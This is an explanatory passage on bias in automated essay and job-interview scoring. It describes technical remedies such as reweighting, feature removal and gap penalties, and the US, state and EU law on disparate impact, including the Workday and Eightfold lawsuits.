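If raters share a prejudice, the most direct remedy is to collect fairer ratings. Suppose four of five raters take half a point off English learners' essays, for an average penalty of 0.4 points. Replacing two of those four with fair raters halves the average penalty to 0.2. A model that copies 60% of its raters' penalty, as in the earlier example, would then take 0.12 points off English learners' scores instead of 0.24.

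This works only if the new raters are free of the prejudice. The evidence that it works is indirect and comes mainly from Quinn's rubric experiment and from Amorim and colleagues' removal of suspect ratings. Better training ratings can make a model look worse against the old test ratings, so a developer who replaces the training ratings has to replace the test ratings too.

### More examples from smaller groups

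Adding answers from a group to the training set helps most when the model was trained on few of them. Guo and colleagues found this with English learners' science answers, where the mix of pupils mattered only in the smallest training sets.

Developers can also add training examples to push a model towards equal pass rates, which is harder. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*. They used data on 2,501 applicants to an American service employer, which had passed 60% of white, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants. They trained models to predict the employer's decisions from questionnaires, interview transcripts or both. Before training, they copied the records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, or created similar artificial ones, until both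 groups' pass rates in the training data matched or exceeded the white rate.

Across 9,702 models, changing the pass rates in the training data narrowed the gap in the models' decisions only slightly and tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers raised the ratio of Black or Hispanic to white pass rates in that data from 0.6 to 1.4, the same ratio in the questionnaire models' decisions rose by only 0.11 for Hispanic applicants and 0.16 for Black applicants. The likely reason is that the models never received anyone's race. When answers reveal little about group membership, a model reproduces only part of its raters' prejudice and only part of a correction for it.

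A language model can write training examples where real ones are scarce. Badola and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o read five essays by pupils from one ethnic group, guess the group and write new essays deserving a given score. They added 1,200 to 3,000 of these, for every group except white pupils, to 10,875 real essays and trained a small neural network on the combined set.

Without the added essays, the network scored every group 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the raters did. With them, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.09, and agreement with the raters held steady. White pupils' over-scoring shrank as well, although nobody had added essays for them. The gap between the most and least favored groups was 0.03 before and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards, so the new essays reduced over-scoring overall but did not narrow the differences between groups. Essays for which the language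 model had guessed the wrong ethnicity worked about as well as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they represented a group's writing. Badola and colleagues could not explain the improvement.

### Removing features that widen the gap

If men get lower performance ratings than women, a model may learn to reward the words "my husband", because they suggest the speaker is a woman. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) give this example in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* and test two ways of dealing with such features. All five researchers worked for HireVue.

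One study used transcripts of recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organization. For each of the 13,518 people hired, it also used a single rating of how good a teacher the person seemed to be. The model predicted that rating from which of 15,517 words an applicant used and from 768 numbers representing the meaning of the answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the ratings of applicants held back for testing.

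The first method removes features in rounds. In each round, the program divides each feature's contribution to the gap by its importance to the prediction, drops the 100 features with the highest ratios, and trains the model again. Rottman and colleagues did this 40 times.

The method is meant to discard features that widen the gap but predict little, but it can discard a word that strongly predicts good teaching as early as one that barely predicts it. In a weighted sum, a feature's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages on it, and its importance is the absolute value of that weight times the feature's spread. Dividing the contribution by the importance cancels the weight, apart from its sign, and leaves only how differently the groups use the word.

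### Penalizing the gap during training

The second method leaves the features in and changes what the training tries to achieve. The program looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ(y − ŷ)² + α Σw² + β Σ(group's average ŷ − overall average ŷ)²

Here y is a person's performance rating, ŷ is the model's prediction and w is a weight. The first sum runs over people and measures prediction error. The second runs over the weights and discourages large ones, which tend to fit chance patterns. The third runs over the groups and measures how far each group's average prediction is from the overall average. The developer chooses α and β, and setting β to 0 gives an ordinary model. Rottman and colleagues penalized gaps by ethnicity, sex and age together. The third sum needs no performance ratings, so it also included applicants who were never hired.

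A simplified case shows what happens as β grows. Suppose that two groups of equal size have average ratings that differ by G, that the features reveal everyone's group, and that the program averages the prediction errors instead of adding them up. Let g be the gap that the model leaves in its predictions. Each group's average is then wrong by (G − g)/2, which adds (G − g)²/4 to the error, while the penalty is β × g²/2. The sum is smallest when

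g = G ÷ (1 + 2β)

A β of 0.5 halves the gap and a β of 4.5 cuts it to a tenth, but no value removes it. Halving the gap adds a quarter as much error as removing it would, so closing the second half adds three times as much error as closing the first.

The teaching data followed the same pattern. Gaps are in standard deviations. In each case, Black applicants, or those aged 40 or over, scored lower. The last column shows how far a model's predictions for Black teachers exceeded their ratings, judged by the pattern for white teachers.

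| Model | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap | Age gap | Overprediction for Black teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 features removed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

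The penalty narrowed the gaps slightly more than removing 4,000 features did, and lowered the correlation about half as much. The first 0.2 reduction in the gap between Black and white applicants lowered the correlation by 0.013, and the last 0.2 lowered it by 0.039.

Suppose the employer keeps the higher-scoring half of applicants, and scores and performance follow bell curves. About 69 of every 100 people kept would then be in the better half of teachers with the original model, 66 with the heaviest penalty and 64 after the removal of 4,000 features. Many employers would consider the drop of three in a hundred under the heaviest penalty small.

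The method equalizes group averages, but groups with equal averages can still pass a high cut-off at different rates. Software predicted each applicant's ethnicity from their name and a still from the video, with a reported accuracy of 87%, so the true gaps may differ somewhat. The results come from one employer and from the company that sells the method.

### Extra weight on the worst errors

Both of those methods require the developer to know people's groups during training, and European data protection law restricts the collection of such information. Putra, Azizah and colleagues, in *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment*, use a technique that needs no group labels. One network scores the interviews while a second, called the adversary, looks for the kinds of interview that the first scores badly and gives them more weight:

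weight = 1 + n × k ÷ Σk

Here n is the number of interviews and k is the adversary's output for one of them. If the outputs for four interviews are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8, so errors on the fourth interview count most when the scoring network is trained. If a model makes most of its mistakes on a neglected group, this weighting helps that group without anyone having to identify it.

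The researchers tried three versions on 1,891 interview answers collected by ETS and on the ChaLearn clips. These are the differences between men and women for the version that did best on fairness, where 0 is ideal:

| Difference between men and women in | ETS: ordinary model | ETS: with adversary | ChaLearn: ordinary model | ChaLearn: with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
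| Pass rate among those the raters would pass | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy | 0.131 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Accuracy became more equal in both collections, but pass rates among suitable people became less equal. The ordinary model's gaps of zero on the ETS answers are misleading. Its accuracy of 0.58 and precision of 0.33 are what a model would get by giving every applicant the same verdict, which treats men and women identically but is useless for choosing between applicants.

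The technique also assumes that large errors come from the model and not from the ratings. If raters marked some good answers down because of the speaker's accent, a fair model's scores would be far from those ratings. The adversary would then give those answers extra weight, which would push the model further toward reproducing the raters' prejudice.

### Correcting a language model's offset

A large language model that scores from a rubric has no training ratings to fix, but a developer can compare its scores with a small human-scored sample and shift the model's scores to correct for the difference. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) works out how large the sample must be. The best model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, scored English learners' grammar about one point below the raters on a five-point scale, but scored the cohesion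 of the same essays only 0.12 points below.

On that collection, five essays were usually enough to show that a model had an offset. On American school essays with one overall score, where the model's offset was only 0.05, the researchers needed 515 essays in one set and 1,460 in another. If s is the spread of the model's errors, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × s ÷ offset)²

Detecting an offset takes fewer essays than measuring it. The published figures imply that the grammar errors had a spread of about 0.63 of a point, so an estimate of the offset from five essays would be uncertain by more than half a point. Getting within 0.1 of a point would take about 150 essays. Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting the offset but did not test this. Sunkavalli tested it with 100 essays. The shift sharply reduced wrongful fails, but many essays that the raters had failed then passed.

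Shifting every score by the same amount does not change the gap between groups. Suppose a model marks English learners 1.0 point too low and other pupils 0.3 too low, and a fifth of the sample are English learners. The average error is 0.44 points. Adding 0.44 to every score leaves English learners 0.56 too low and other pupils 0.14 too high.

Stretching the scale can narrow some gaps that shifting it cannot. If bunching explains GPT-4o's extra penalty for Asian American pupils in the ETS test, multiplying the distance of every essay's score from the average by 1.5 (the inverse of the two-thirds estimated earlier) would remove that penalty without using anyone's ethnicity. It would also make the model's random errors 50% larger.

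### Sending doubtful answers to people

Texas already has people score the answers on which its engine is least likely to match a human rater. Whether this narrows a gap between groups depends on whose answers people score. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pupils are English learners, that the engine scores each of them 0.2 of a point too low, and that fair raters score 16 of the 100 essays instead. If English learners' essays are as likely to be among the 16 as other pupils' essays, 16% of English learners get a fair score and their average penalty falls only to 0.17 of a point. If half of the 16 essays are theirs, 40% of them get a fair score and the average penalty falls to 0.12.

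Sending unreliable-looking scores to human raters doesn't correct a prejudice that the engine learned from its raters. An engine that has copied the raters' penalty agrees with them, so its unfair scores would look like its most reliable ones. Even when routing works, it adds the cost of paying raters.

### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

An employer in the United States cannot add points to a group's scores because of, for example, its members' race or sex. Since 1991, Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The clause, as published in the EEOC's *Title VII Civil Rights Act 1964*, does not mention age. It also does not apply to a state's scoring of school essays, which are not employment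 tests.

Congress was reacting to "race-norming", which means reporting each person's rank within their own racial group. The US Employment Service did this with an aptitude test on which Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants. If white applicants average 50 and Black applicants 40, with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 45 is at the 31st percentile for a white applicant and the 69th for a Black one. Employers may no longer do this, even with a legitimate business reason (*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, 2020).

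The ban rules out several remedies that work well mathematically, such as training a separate model for each group or measuring each sex against its own average. Hickman and colleagues think it is probably illegal to include an applicant's group in the data a hiring model uses to score them. Rottman and colleagues argue that feature removal and the penalty are lawful because the program uses group membership only while building the model. Once the model is built, two applicants who give the same answer get the same score.

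That is the best argument for the penalty, and test makers set a precedent for it when they drop a question that puts one group at a disadvantage. Kim (2022) adds legal support in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. She objects to treating every model built with attention to race as discrimination that needs a special justification, because this assumes that the model was neutral before anyone considered race. The statute also lets applicants challenge an employer that refuses to adopt a suitable alternative with less adverse impact, which gives employers a reason to look for such models.

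The opposing argument is that a penalty can do indirectly what the ban forbids. In the simplified case above, where the features reveal everyone's group, a heavy penalty has the same effect as adding points to every member of the lower-scoring group. Real transcripts reveal less about group membership, but Rottman and colleagues' own example shows the mechanism. One feature lowered an applicant's predicted rating in the original model and raised it under a penalty. Its weight changed because raising it narrowed the gap, not because the feature had become a better sign of good teaching.

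The wording of the ban does not settle whether it covers a penalty, since a penalty alters the test before anyone takes it. A penalty is easiest to defend when it is light and moves weight between features that predict about equally well, and hardest when it is heavy and applied to features that reveal group membership. An employer can check which kind it has by comparing each applicant's scores from the models with and without the penalty. If group membership explains most of the changes, the penalty is close to race-norming. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) predicts that legal challenges to diversity measures will continue whoever is president.

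### When a gap should be closed

In the teaching data, the heaviest penalty nearly removed the Black–white gap in predictions, but the organization had rated its Black teachers 0.44 standard deviations below its white ones, so the model overpredicted their ratings by 0.42. If the ratings were fair, the penalty hides a real difference, and the employer will hire some people who do less well than expected. If prejudice lowered the ratings, the penalized model is more accurate, and the apparent overprediction measures the prejudice. Rottman and colleagues say that the right choice depends on which is true, which cannot be determined from their data.

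Three kinds of evidence could:

| Test | If the gap is bias | If the gap is a real difference in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters the same answer under different names or in different voices | The ratings change | The ratings stay the same |
| Compare people with equal scores on a later result that the raters did not judge | The lower-scoring group does better than its scores predict | It does about as well, or slightly worse |
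| Compare people with similar schooling | Most of the gap remains | Much of the gap disappears |

For the teachers, the second test could use their pupils' progress instead of an impression of their quality. Supervisors' opinions are a weaker check. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Employment Service's aptitude test correlated somewhat less well with supervisors' ratings for Black workers than for white ones. Either the aptitude test or the supervisors' ratings could have caused the difference. The third test can also mislead if raters dislike a style of speaking that people pick up at particular schools.

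A gap can have both causes. If experiments showed that prejudice accounted for 0.15 of the 0.44, the fair target would be a gap of about 0.29 in the ratings, not zero. Developers usually choose β based on how much accuracy the model loses, which does not measure how much of the gap is unfair.

The purpose of the score also matters. Schools use essay scores to help decide which pupils get extra English lessons, so a penalty that erased a real gap would deprive pupils of lessons they need. Better teaching would narrow that gap, and the scores have to stay accurate to show whether it has. Employers use hiring scores to decide who gets a job, and they may reasonably give up a little accuracy for a more balanced shortlist, provided that they do so lawfully and know what they are giving up.

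## When a difference in scores breaks the law

Employers trade some accuracy for a balanced shortlist partly because an unbalanced one can be illegal. American law recognizes two kinds of job discrimination. Intentional discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using, without a good enough business reason, a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group more than others. Title VII does not cover disability or age, which fall under separate laws, and the age law protects people aged 40 and over.

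An employer that set a higher cut-off for women would be discriminating intentionally. Scoring software rarely involves such an open rule. If a model learned from its raters to mark down a phrase common among one group, the employer may have had no discriminatory purpose, and knowing about the gap does not by itself prove one. Applicants who object to a score therefore rely mainly on disparate impact. If they win such a claim under Title VII, they can get back pay and a change in the practice, but not the extra damages available for intentional discrimination.

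### A disparate-impact claim, step by step

The idea dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about a company that required a high school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, a claim that reaches trial has three steps:

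1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The figures from the Monash hiring experiment, which did not lead to a lawsuit, illustrate these steps. If an American employer had interviewed only the top quarter of applicants by the tool's scores, it would have shortlisted men at about 0.65 times the rate of women. The difference is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rejected man could name the use of the scores as the practice that caused the gap. He would not have to show which of the model's weights were responsible, because the statute treats a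 process as a single practice when its parts cannot be separated.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that screened out one group. An employer therefore could not defend such a test by showing that it hired equal numbers of men and women.

At the second step, the employer would need evidence about the job it was filling. The tool's scores predicted whether applicants found a new job, but not how well they would design websites. The Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, accept evidence that a test's scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job needs. The 0.24 correlation between HireVue's scores and job performance is evidence of the first kind, but only for the jobs it covered. The warehouse that tested its packers' English would have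 none of these kinds of evidence.

At the third step, the rejected man could propose going back to human recruiters, whose shortlist was more balanced. But their scores were less predictive, so they were probably not equally effective. He would have a stronger case if he proposed the same tool with a light penalty on the score gap. In the teaching data described earlier, such a penalty removed about a third of the Black–white gap and made the predictions slightly less accurate. The claim could then depend on whether the court accepts a slightly less accurate tool as "equally effective" and whether the ban on adjusting scores allows the penalty.

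Age claims are harder to win. The federal age law lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

### What the four-fifths rule decides

The four-fifths rule is well known but has limited legal weight, because it comes from the 1978 guidelines, not the statute. Courts may consider it, but they also ask whether chance could explain the difference.

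The two approaches can give different results. If a small firm passes five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, which breaks the rule, but chance could easily produce that difference. If a large employer passes 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the rule, but the difference is about seven times its standard error, and a court could accept it as proof of an impact. The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule in both cases.

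### Suing the company that made the software

Employers usually buy their scoring software, so applicants have to decide whether to sue the employer, the vendor or both. The leading case on vendors, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns the screening of job applications, not the scoring of interviews. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and getting none of them. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automated.

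One of the disputed tools compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application. It reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Interview platforms group applicants into similar tiers.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' "agent" (Seyfarth, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, to software that did more than apply their criteria by rote. The same reasoning could cover a vendor whose interview scores decide who meets a recruiter. It would fit less well if a recruiter watched every interview and treated the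 score as one opinion. Employers do not escape liability by buying a tool, and a lawyer quoted in Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) warns that they answer for their vendors' mistakes.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people must opt in to join, and more than 15,000 have. In 2026 she ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

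Judge Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not protect applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state. She disagreed because the company allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, a vendor is directly liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is also liable.

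Judge Lin also let a disability claim based on proxies proceed. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This does not answer the claim, because a model can penalize a group it has no label for, as the résumé experiments showed. Judge Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

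The dispute is now mainly about evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not see Workday's own bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and attorney-client privilege covered it (Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the applicants permission to sue as a class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the data exchanged in the case does not include age.

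Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a case because employers rejected them, so their accounts cannot show whether rejection was more common where the feature was on. Finding that out would require rejection rates for all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

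Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Whether an applicant's score is a consumer report

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* could give job applicants a right to see their scores without proving discrimination. Eightfold's software rates how well candidates fit a job. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that it also labels people, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before anyone reads their applications. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled data about them without the disclosures and consent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. The 1970 act regulates companies that assemble reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' argument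 that Eightfold's "Match Score" is such a report.

If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would need the applicant's permission to obtain the score and would have to notify the applicant before and after rejecting them because of it. The applicant could also dispute errors. Eightfold replies that it only makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

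A win for the plaintiffs might not extend to recorded interviews. They accuse Eightfold of collecting personal data from third parties, whereas an interview score is based on what the applicant told the employer's own platform. National Law Review notes that the act exempts information that comes solely from dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. An interview vendor could rely on that exemption more easily than Eightfold could.

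### The federal government changes sides

The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley early in his case and cited its own guidance on adverse impact from AI. It has since deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law.

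The Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in the opinion that sets out the three steps. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It argued mainly that almost any hiring method affects some group more than another, so employers protect themselves by making decisions based on race. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009.

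The opinion would make each step harder for applicants. They would have to show that the practice alone caused the gap in scores. The employer would need only a rational business purpose, and tests would be "presumptively job-related". Applicants would then need specific evidence of an alternative that works equally well. On this reading, the rejected man in the Monash example would almost certainly lose at the second step, and even the warehouse might win by mentioning safety instructions.

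The presumption in favor of every test is the most doubtful part of the opinion. In 1989 the Supreme Court put the burden of persuasion about business reasons on the applicant, and Congress overrode that in 1991, as the opinion acknowledges. The presumption restores much of the advantage that employers lost. The opinion's concern about race-based decisions is stronger, because a heavy penalty on a score gap comes close to basing decisions on race.

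The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Private lawsuits and claims under state law continue, but the opinion changes who brings them, because applicants can no longer expect the government to investigate a gap in scores or pay for the statistics.

Other agencies are acting on the opinion. The OPM, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the guidelines themselves, according to Ogletree Deakins. That would end the four-fifths rule's official status, though courts could still weigh the same figures. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. Those reports do not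 contain interview pass rates, but the agency can use them to decide which employers to look at.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that tests and then changes its model may seem to be acting on race, but one that doesn't test may lose a private lawsuit.

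### The states go the other way

Several states have strengthened their own rules while the federal government has withdrawn:

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, video interviews | Employers must tell applicants that AI will analyze the recording, explain what it assesses and get consent | Since January 2020 |
| Illinois, all hiring | Employers must not use AI with a discriminatory effect, and must give notice when they use it | Since January 2026 |
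| California, civil rights | Discrimination law covers automated systems, and employers must keep their records for four years | Since October 2025 |
| California, privacy | Employers must give notice, explain on request how the system was used and usually offer an opt-out or an appeal | From January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Employers cannot use AI as a defense against discrimination claims | Since October 2026 |
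| Colorado | Employers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, explain rejections and allow an appeal | Postponed to June 30, 2026, then stayed by a court that April |

Illinois's video law deals most directly with interview scoring, but it sets no penalty. It requires employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. California's civil rights rules state that analyzing a person's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by disability, national origin or race, so a vendor that scores delivery faces a greater legal risk there than one that scores only a transcript.

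Colorado's law was the broadest, covering education as well as hiring. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. The challengers argued that requiring AI systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech and imposes the state's beliefs. The judge suspended enforcement on April 27, 2026, after both sides noted that the legislature might amend or replace the law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

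### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required any automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions to have had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day.

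For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested, then divides each share by the largest one. The auditor does this for race, sex and combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. No result counts as a fail, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the figure would help an applicant who sued.

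An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can also miss a larger gap at the employer's cutoff. The two groups from earlier average 50 and 47, with a standard deviation of 10. About 56% of the first group and 44% of the second score above the median of 48.5, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.79 between the second group's rate and the first's. If the employer interviews only people who score above 66.4, the ratio is 0.52.

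In some cases the city lets employers rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data, which can hide even more. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a call center job and 60% of each group pass. For a second job, 100 from each group apply, and 20% of one group and 8% of the other pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.40 for the second job but 0.98 for the two jobs together. Sellers describes Stanford University research that found the same problem in practice, where a tool passed an audit overall while systematically screening out some groups.

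Compliance appears to be poor. Researchers led by Lucas Wright examined 391 employers in the city and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. New York's state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

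### Hiring and education under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk any system meant to evaluate job candidates, evaluate learning outcomes or decide admissions, so broadly the same duties apply to interview scorers and exam markers. The developer must examine the training data for bias, document the system, test its accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it. The school or employer must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell applicants or pupils that it is being used. Someone harmed by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

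These high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for hiring and education.

Since February 2025, employers and schools in the EU have been barred from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission takes the ban to cover job applicants too. The ban concerns inferences from the face, voice or other bodily data, so it doesn't cover software that scores only a transcript. A university could use a presentation-coaching program that counts a student's smiles or measures loudness, but not one that concludes from them that the student is nervous.

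### Why schools are different

American pupils have much weaker legal protection than American job applicants. Title VII covers only employment. Title VI, the equivalent law for schools that receive federal money, bans discrimination by race, color and national origin, and federal agencies once read it to cover disparate impact too.

In 2000 a federal judge applied much the same three steps to a challenge by pupils to Texas's graduation test. He found that the test had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic pupils, but upheld it because it served an educational purpose and the plaintiffs had not proved that an equally effective alternative existed. The next year, in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. A pupil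 can still sue over intentional discrimination, but intent is very hard to prove when an essay engine does the scoring.

In practice, pupils are usually left with rescoring, which in Texas the district requests and may have to pay for. Rescoring can correct one pupil's score, but pupils have almost no way to challenge a pattern, even if an engine marked every English learner half a point too low. Job applicants can rarely have an interview scored again, but they can challenge a pattern across thousands of people.

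### What each safeguard can detect

Audits, notices, explanations and appeals find different faults:

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A large gap between groups | Whether the gap is fair, faults that affect few people, and people who never got a score |
| Notice | That a computer will score the performance | Whether the score is right |
| Explanation | An irrelevant reason or a garbled transcript | A pattern across many people |
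| Appeal | One person's score that is too low | A prejudice that the reviewer shares, and errors nobody appeals |

An audit would do little for a deaf applicant whose answers the software mistranscribed, because so few deaf people apply. Advance notice would let her ask for a human transcript, and an explanation that included the automatic transcript would let her prove the error afterwards. Only an audit has much chance of detecting that English learners are marked down by a fraction of a point, since no single score looks wrong.

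Notice to applicants also matters because other remedies depend on it. Experts cited by Claims Journal say lawsuits over hiring software are rare partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used it.

Explanations are the least reliable of the four when a large language model writes them for its own scores. A better explanation would show how a single change, such as correcting a misheard word, affects the score.

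None of the four requires anyone to compare scores with a later result, such as job performance or course grades, although that comparison is among the best ways to tell a fair gap from a biased one. American employers need such evidence mainly at the second step of a disparate-impact claim, the step that the June 2026 opinion would weaken most.
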